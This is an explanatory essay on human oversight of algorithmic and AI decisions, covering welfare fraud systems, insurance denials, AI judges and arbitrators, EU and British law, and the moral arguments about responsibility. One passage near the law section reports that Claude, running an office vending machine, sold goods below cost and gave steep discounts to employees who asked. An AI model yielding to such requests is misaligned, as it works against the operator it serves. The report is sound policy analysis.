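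An earlier version of the study gives that argument some indirect support. Workers with access to the algorithm became less likely to investigate families with high scores and more likely to investigate families with low ones. They can't simply have been obeying the score, so at least part of the benefit probably came from how they combined it with other information. Perhaps seeing the score reassured them that they had taken the family's history into account, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

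*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past or on particular risk factors. Ignoring a middling score is reasonable, because it is weak evidence either way. The explanations are harder to assess, since a caseworker could give them even when the algorithm was right.

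### MiDAS and Robodebt

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records to detect fraud. Until August 2015, it could issue a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

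The agency later reviewed these findings. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them by itself, and 85 per cent were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

The error rate was about half as high when employees were involved, but their involvement may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Employees may have received the cases with better evidence, and then their findings would have been more accurate even if they had checked nothing. If both groups had started out alike, human involvement would have removed more than half of the false accusations. Among every 100 accusations by MiDAS, 85 were false and 15 true. To bring the false share down to 44 per cent while keeping all 15 true ones, employees would have had to discard about 73 of the 85 false accusations, or 86 per cent of them.

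The 44 per cent is also a very poor result for a process that included people. Employees who work from the same faulty match and follow the same rule about unanswered questionnaires will repeat many of the same mistakes. The agency's review covered only findings of fraud, so it can't show how much real fraud either process missed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed a human check. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, software divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every two weeks unless they proved otherwise.

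Suppose someone had no work for the first half of a year, claimed benefits, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. The software would average this to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. The person had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but would now appear to have hidden A$13,000. Although the arithmetic is correct, the conclusion is wrong for anyone with an irregular income, including many people who need benefits for part of a year.

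Removing the check let the government increase these reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, with far more cases per employee. In 2019 the government conceded in court that debts based only on averaging were unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Human review would not necessarily have prevented this. An employee told to apply the averaging rule would have approved the same debts more slowly. Some people with more independence did object. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan was probably unlawful without new legislation, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaged debts. But each tribunal ruling settled only one person's case, and the scheme continued. The most important human decision was whether to adopt the rule, and officials and ministers decided badly without using a machine.

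### 1.2 seconds per claim

A person can also approve an algorithm's decisions while checking almost nothing. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected claims for payment. Software picked out claims for tests and treatments that Cigna would not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

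At 1.2 seconds per claim, one doctor can reject 3,000 claims an hour. All 300,000 rejections would have taken one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these reviews were nominal even though every rejection had a doctor's name on it.

Cigna disputed the report. It described the software as a simple matching of codes, without artificial intelligence, and pointed out that the reviews concerned payment for care patients had already received. If the policy plainly excluded a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor might have had little to add. The speed proves that the doctors did not assess individual patients, but establishing that the rejections were wrong would require a full review of a random sample of the claims.

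MiDAS, Robodebt and Cigna became known because they went badly or because reporters found them shocking. An automated system that pays correct benefits on time attracts no inquiry, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often automation fails. They also lack a comparison group, which makes it hard to say how many of the mistakes a careful reviewer would have caught. They do prove that such failures can happen, and they show how. Michigan and Australia each had one faulty rule that affected tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anybody with the power to stop it did so, which is more damage than a single careless official could have done.

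### Language models as judges

Bail scores and fraud detectors make predictions or match records, but a language model can also write a judgment with reasons. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court ruling that either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question) or departed from it.

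The model's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant facts. A Washington Post column, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, notes that this could be a fault in human judges or a sign of their superior wisdom.

The experiment can't settle which it is, because it has no right answer to compare the rulings with. The model did better if "better" means applying the law as written, but ignoring the defendant, as it did, is a defect if judges should sometimes soften a rule that would be too harsh in a particular case. The sample of 31 judges is also small, and much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o.

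A newer model could presumably follow an instruction to be merciful, but getting it to balance mercy against the law may be harder. In another experiment, language models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and those told to be just disregarded legal rules, while people balanced the two. The models also gave more consistent answers than people did. This is mostly an advantage, since a defendant's fate shouldn't depend on which judge is on duty. But the 62 bail judges made different mistakes, while one model used in every courtroom would repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Posner thinks language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

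### An arbitrator with human sign-off

Private arbitration is closer to using an AI judge, because the parties can agree on who decides their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who don't need a hearing. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 annotated awards and both parties must opt in.

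The software first summarises each side's submissions, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the software's draft, so they can't tell whether the human rewrote it or only signed it.

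There were few results by mid-2026. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had issued no awards by March. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers liked the idea but were reluctant to try it first.

The American Arbitration Association nevertheless cites "early results" in which cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. It is unclear whether these came from real disputes or from tests. They also don't match another of the association's figures. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that figure as a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would make cases 40 to 50 per cent faster.

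Even if the claims are right, human review limits the gain. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent. If these come mostly from the arbitrator's time, each case still takes 55 to 65 per cent of the usual time, so an arbitrator can handle about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. Doctors who supervised AMIE's consultations or read mammograms with AI support made similar gains. Much larger savings would require the arbitrator to read less, and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the association has published no firm guidance on how thorough the review must be.

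ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian company, launched a similar service for small disputes in August. Its software makes the findings and reaches the decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. The company promises an award in less than two months for a fixed fee. It hasn't said how often its arbitrators disagree with the software, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether they are a real check.

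Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes an award that a Quebec court annulled in April 2026. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in it, and the sole arbitrator had still signed and issued it. Invented citations are among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look them up in a few minutes. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the question was whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties had chosen. The court did not object to the use of AI as such.

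The losing party in the United States might have less success. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government he doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award there, because courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. The human arbitrator may therefore be the last person able to correct the software's mistakes. Arbitration is also confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how an arbitrator reached a decision. Providers could remove much of the doubt by publishing how long their arbitrators spend on each case and how often they change the software's draft.

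## What the law requires a human to decide

The American Arbitration Association keeps a human arbitrator by choice. In other fields the law requires a person, but that person's duties range from examining every case to being available if someone complains.

### Decisions made solely by software

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A firm may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in and contest the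 result.

The word "solely" gives firms a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed off one way of doing this. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted the facts behind her score, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

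Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, nobody could be made to explain such a refusal. The agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how the agency calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so firms must obey it even if nobody complains.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, which could cause problems as machines become more accurate. If a machine is wrong in one case out of 100, a reviewer who corrects every error will agree with it in the other 99. If courts measured reliance only by how often reviewers agreed with the machine, a more accurate score would be more likely to count as the decision, even at a bank whose staff examined every application.

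Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The British version, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now contains Articles 22A to 22D, which *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Firms may now generally make such decisions, provided they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, with Parliament's approval, so the test could change without a new Act.

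In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) from human intervention. Involvement happens before the decision and takes it outside the ADM rules, while intervention is a review that someone can request afterwards.

These two options require very different amounts of work. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a manager needs five minutes to consider each application. Meaningful involvement in every decision takes about 42 hours. If software decides instead and 5 per cent of applicants ask for a review, the reviews take about two hours. The saving depends on few people asking, and some may not ask because they don't know they can. For example, many of the people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud never saw its questionnaire. A low number of requests for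 review is therefore poor evidence that the decisions were right.

ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who thought their software only supported decisions because a manager selected the candidates. But managers with many applications looked at the high scorers and hardly glanced at the rest. The regulator treats the rejection of those low scorers as solely automated, even if a manager clicked the button and properly considered other candidates for the same job. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* explains that under the draft guidance a reviewer must be trained to understand the system, must consider the relevant data, and must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Reviewing only a sample of decisions would not be enough.

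The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code that courts must take into account will follow. Until then, many firms may not recognise their own automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and notes that many firms call their systems "decision support". In another survey cited by the ICO, 37 per cent of 1,000 recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The surveys covered different groups, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

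### Systems that a person must be able to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that high-risk AI systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

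These duties are meant to make oversight possible. They don't require a person to approve each output, and one supervisor could have any number of cases as long as the oversight remains effective. A regulator might argue that nobody can effectively oversee 3,000 decisions an hour, but only once the duties take effect. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

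Article 14 does set a minimum number of human reviewers for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

Even under this rule, the supervision ratio can rise as the software improves. Suppose cameras scan a million faces a day and wrongly match one in 10,000. Two three-minute checks on each of the 100 false matches take ten hours. If the software improves to one false match in 100,000, the checks take one hour. The second check can also prevent many mistakes. If each person wrongly confirms a tenth of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only a hundredth. But they look at the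 same two pictures, so they will probably share some mistakes.

### Decisions reserved to judges and doctors

The AI Act comes closest to reserving a decision for humans in its recital on courts, which reads "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself. The binding articles classify software that helps judges apply the law as high-risk, which makes it subject to the oversight duties, but they do not expressly ban automated judgments.

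Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in ruling T-323 of 2024, holding that AI may assist judges but may not replace their reasoning, and that judges must disclose and check what they use. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT questions in a case about whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from medical fees, and had included the answers in his judgment. The court let the judgment stand because he had reached his decision before he consulted the software. That would be hard to check in other cases, since usually only the judge knows whether the decision came first.

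Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. This last requirement matters because a rule that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed Cigna's rejections at 1.2 seconds each.

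California's rule restricts denials but lets insurers automate approvals. If software approves 90 per cent of requests, doctors need to examine only the other 10 per cent, so each doctor can cover ten times as many requests. Approvals have less need of human review because they are less likely to harm the patient, whose own doctor has already recommended the treatment, although it may still be unnecessary. A similar rule in bail law would let software release defendants but require a judge to jail them. The risk would then fall on the public, who would have no safeguard equivalent to the doctor's recommendation.

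In September 2026 California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a ban has the same problem as the word "solely" in the GDPR, because its effect depends on how much a manager must do before the decision no longer counts as the software's.

### Supervisors without a fixed number of machines

German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle can't continue by itself. This person needs technical training, such as an engineering degree, but doesn't have to watch continuously. One supervisor may look after several vehicles, and the law doesn't specify how many.

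Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensed company to take responsibility for vehicles that travel with nobody in charge on board. The company must detect and respond to problems during the journey, but the Act sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

How the law classifies a job can indirectly limit how many machines one person supervises. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the British government, distinguishes a remote assistant from a remote driver. A driver is anyone who steers, brakes, or monitors the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". One person could hardly watch forty cars closely enough to brake in time. A company can therefore assign more cars to each person, and avoid the stricter duties of driving, by designing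 the job so that nobody monitors the road.

A Pentagon directive on weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise.

### What limits the ratio when no statute does

The table shows how much human time the main rules require.

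| Rule | Human time required | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Some for each significant decision, or a review on request under some exceptions | In force |
| British Articles 22A to 22D | A review on request | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough for effective oversight, and two checks before acting on a biometric match | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
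| California's rule on medical necessity | A clinician's review of each denial | In force since January 2025 |
| German technical supervision | Enough to respond when a vehicle needs approval | In force since 2021 |
| British operator licensing | Whatever the licence requires | Planned for 2027 |

None of these rules caps the number of machines or cases per person. If a firm's decisions double, it can give each reviewer twice as many, at least until a regulator or court finds that the reviews have become nominal. Goodall found in 2024 that some American states required remote operators to be available during driverless tests, but that no jurisdiction required one operator per vehicle. Aviation rules are an exception, requiring two pilots per airliner and limiting each pilot to one small drone at a time. Fixed numbers are easy to enforce, but they don't change when the machines improve, so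 drone companies need waivers.

A regulator could set a standard of service for driverless vehicles, such as an immediate answer to 97 per cent of requests for help. This would suit them better than a fixed ratio of vehicles to supervisors. The ratio could rise without a new rule as the vehicles came to need less help, but the company couldn't raise it by leaving them to wait. The standard would also have to cover days when many vehicles need help at once.

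Licensing gives a regulator a way to impose such a standard. The Law Commission proposed that companies driving vehicles remotely should need a licence and a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the operation is safe), and should owe a duty of candour to the regulator, which could set conditions. With similar powers over remote assistance, the regulator could make a company justify a move from 20 cars per assistant to 40, and demand the intervention figures that American companies refused to give Senator Markey.

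Liability can also give companies a reason to keep human reviewers. Suppose that approving a machine's medical recommendation without reading it has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $500,000 claim, an expected cost of $50. A five-minute review by a doctor who earns $200 an hour costs about $17. If reviews prevent 60 per cent of the claims, each one saves $30 on average, so whoever pays the claims has a reason to fund them. If the machine becomes ten times safer, the same review saves only $3, less than it costs. Liability therefore limits how many machines one person supervises only while the machines are dangerous enough, whereas a rule that a licensed doctor must review each case applies however safe they become.

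How well liability controls staffing depends on who bears it. British law makes the insurer of an automated vehicle pay for damage the vehicle causes while driving itself. An insurer that expects more claims at 1:80 than at 1:40 can charge more for the higher ratio, if it has the data. By contrast, the Law Commission found that the main accountability for remote driving fell on the individual driver, even if the organisation was at fault. This is a poor way to control staffing, because an overworked driver has no power to hire more people. The commission also recommended banning remote driving from abroad until an international agreement makes it possible to enforce the law there.

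### Who answers for software agents

Liability works only if there is someone to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case was simple because one company ran the chatbot and dealt with the customer. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) consider agents that deal with other companies' agents. Current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap".

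One proposal is a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal limits, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. A company could then run thousands of agents under one person's name. The register would make it easier to find someone to sue, but wouldn't by itself give that person time to supervise the agents. The software checks might replace some of that supervision, but only where people had foreseen the problem and written a suitable limit. The proposal is untested, and its authors list empirical validation as an open question.

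They also leave open whether the company that deploys an agent should face strict liability, meaning it pays for harm even if it was not at fault. They warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. For supervision, strict liability has an advantage over a rule based on fault. A company that pays only when it is careless may keep a nominal reviewer as evidence of care. If it has to pay anyway, it has a financial reason to keep only reviewers who prevent more harm than they cost.

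Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act need not apply to most agents, because they count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also consider the article's approach ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. One of their examples is an office vending machine that Anthropic's Claude ran for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Having a person approve every sale would have defeated the purpose of the agent, and a single discount might have looked harmless to a reviewer. Someone who checked the accounts each week would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

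### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that most rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways they can't do well. He also argued that the policies cause harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

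The first objection is too strong if it means that oversight never works. Child protection workers in Allegheny County followed the algorithm less often when its scores were wrong. But reviewers have caught a low share of errors in enough experiments that no agency should assume its staff will do as well as Allegheny County's. The second objection holds however good the reviewers are, because a reviewer can't repair a system that should not exist, and having one may make the system easier to approve.

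Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or its elected representatives, would then have to approve. This might have stopped Robodebt, but only if someone outside the government had the power to refuse, since officials went ahead despite legal warnings. Britain has adopted the disclosure part of this idea. Central government bodies must publish details of algorithms that significantly influence public decisions, and the ICO reports that the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. The disclosure rule does not require anyone to approve these systems, though, and if the public had to vote on each of them, the votes could become a formality.

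Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object that lawmakers often require a human without specifying the human's role. They identify nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, justifying the decision, treating those affected with dignity, bearing responsibility, slowing the process down and preserving a job. These roles can conflict, because correcting errors takes time with the evidence and explaining a decision with dignity takes time with the person affected. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to specify the role and then regulate the person and machine as one system, including training and workload. Such a law could limit the number of cases per reviewer without setting the same limit for every field.

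Defenders of oversight rules can reply that an agency can test whether its reviewers do their job. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes a proposal to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. British law already gives agencies some reason to check, because a decision with only nominal review counts as solely automated and requires the safeguards for such decisions. The ICO cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking, but these answers don't show how many errors the checks catch.

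Planting known errors in the reviewer's work would be a better audit. If a reviewer corrects 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The auditor would also have to measure false overrides, and repeat the test whenever the workload or the software changed. The test can show whether a reviewer corrects errors, but not whether applicants feel that anyone listened to them. An agency that ran it before adopting a system would have part of the evidence Green wants it to publish, and could find out how many cases each reviewer can handle before the catch rate falls.

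## Moral arguments for a human decision-maker, and surveys of public opinion

If people deserve a human decision for its own sake, a human reviewer could be worth having even if they never improve a decision. The main moral arguments for human decisions appeal to responsibility, individual justice, reciprocity and self-government. They differ in how much human time they require. An argument limits how many machines one person can supervise only if it requires someone to consider each case, rather than just oversee thousands of them.

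### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator that control by describing how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour in ways neither can predict. Matthias concludes that some of the harm such machines do cannot fairly be blamed on anyone. In one of his examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting.

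An operator who can't predict any single error may still know roughly how many there will be. A hospital that runs 100,000 scans through software with an error rate of one in 1,000 should expect about 100 errors. It chose to take that risk and can answer for the choice. Matthias replies that statistics give no guarantee against an error and so don't settle who is responsible for it. That conclusion seems hasty, because we often blame people for taking risks, including drivers who speed past a school without hitting anyone. But he is right that the hospital's answer is incomplete, since it can tell a patient why it uses the software but perhaps not why the software missed her tumour.

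How much this matters depends on what responsibility is. It can mean owing others an explanation, or being a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about machines largely repeats an older one about how much weight those reactions should have. One supervisor could explain the policy behind thousands of decisions and, with good records, much about any single decision. It is harder to justify resenting that supervisor for a harm they had no real chance to prevent.

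Matthias also considers having an expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and adds that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That last claim is wrong in general. If a pathologist needs ten minutes to make a diagnosis and two to check one, the software lets each pathologist cover five times as many patients, and a person is still responsible for every diagnosis. His objection is stronger for machines that act too fast for anyone to approve their decisions, such as a system controlling sixteen lifts at once.

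Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses this gap in responsibility to argue that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He imagines an armed aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for such deaths. The programmers can't be, because they could not control what an autonomous machine would decide and may have warned the army of the risk. The commander did not choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't be held fully responsible for them.

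Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies attack the communication links. He also doubts that approval is always enough. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire and still depend on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame. So even with one person per machine, it may be unclear who is responsible if that person can't check what the machine reports.

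Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines. This would allow a very high supervision ratio, since a general can accept responsibility for ten thousand drones as easily as for ten. Volunteering also makes it less unfair to blame the general. But the arrangement separates blame from control, and the penalty can't grow with the harm, because the general has only one career to lose. It would protect potential victims better if the general could also refuse to use the machines.

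### Control without approving each action

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it. They argue that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee such control, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on.

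The first, tracking, requires that the system respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Their example of a failure is software trained to tell wolves from huskies. It answered correctly only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised soldiers through a similar coincidence in its training data would not be under control, even if it did well in tests.

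The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because nobody meets both requirements.

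Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control from far away or long beforehand, whereas other writers on autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. On their view, one person could meet the tracing condition for thousands of machines. The limit is how much that person can understand. Ten thousand cars with the same software might need only one well-informed engineer, while ten hospital systems from ten suppliers might need ten. Someone would also have to test that each system tracks the right facts, but the amount of testing depends more on the variety of situations than on the number of machines.

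The account doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track or how reliably, and meeting its two conditions doesn't ensure good decisions. Under the account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control. Australia's Robodebt scheme arguably met the conditions too, because the software did what officials wanted and lawyers had warned them about it. This kind of control makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but it would not have prevented the false debts.

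### The nearest person takes the blame

Keeping a person near the machine can also put blame on someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation instead of a driver.

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed them the level of cooling water directly, and the reading they used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early news reports nevertheless attributed the accident to human error, meaning errors by the operators, not by the designers or managers.

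In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suspected that Uber was not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later chose not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since she was looking down shortly before the crash. Elish objects to dividing blame in a way that bears little relation to who had control.

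This outcome isn't inevitable. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how often the outcome occurs.

A high supervision ratio increases the danger that reviewers will be blamed unfairly. Suppose a reviewer signs off 30 decisions an hour for 1,600 hours a year, and the machine makes a harmful error in one case in 1,000. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of these errors, about 19 harmful decisions a year will still go out under the reviewer's name. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to prevent them with only two minutes per case. An employer that wants a person to answer for each decision therefore has to give that person enough time to affect the outcome, or accept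 the blame itself.

Some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, considers choices in which every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People cope by deceiving themselves, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. A machine could make the choice instead, so that nobody has to feel guilty. But according to Danaher, we get this benefit only if we accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

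Someone still has to write the rule that the machine follows, so responsibility may move to that person. That might be an improvement, since choosing a rule in advance is probably easier than choosing between two patients at the bedside. The larger danger is that an organisation could pass off an avoidable mistake as a tragic choice. Danaher's argument also covers only a minority of the decisions in medicine and justice. Whether a scan shows a tumour, for example, usually has a right answer, and someone who gets it wrong has made a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

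### Judging the individual case

Suppose two 22-year-old defendants each have two earlier arrests and one missed court date. A risk score based on these facts treats them alike, although one missed court because he was in hospital. According to the argument from individual justice, a person has to judge his case because people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case, and a statistical tool can only generalise from other people's cases.

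Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which he describes as assessing a case without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that the growing use of predictive algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. The law has traditionally based its picture of a defendant on careful evaluation of the individual, while these algorithms rely on facts about whole populations.

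But the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that human decisions which look individual usually rest on generalisations too. A judge who believes the defendant's story about the hospital may do so because similar stories have usually turned out to be true. The software's designers could also add hospital stays to the score.

Defenders can reply that the next defendant will have a reason nobody thought to add. Perhaps he missed court because he stopped to pull a stranger out of a river. A person can see that this matters the first time they hear it, whereas a score with a fixed list of inputs can't consider it. The reply is weaker against language models, which can read an account that nobody anticipated. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o paid little attention to a defendant's sympathetic circumstances, but that doesn't show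 that machines can't consider them.

If the argument succeeds, someone who oversees thousands of cases can't do what it requires, because the decisive fact is often one that the machine is unlikely to flag. Having a human decide isn't enough either. The bail judges who decided from a written report, typically without asking the defendant anything, might never have heard about the hospital stay. Review on request is a possible compromise that takes far less human time, but it only helps defendants who know that the software left out something important, such as time in hospital.

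### A judge who could stand trial

In the 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who pass judgment should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. Because a machine can't stand trial, they think it shouldn't judge people who can, though they would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants. They consider this a more lasting reason to keep human judges than accuracy, which they accept will become a weaker reason as machines improve.

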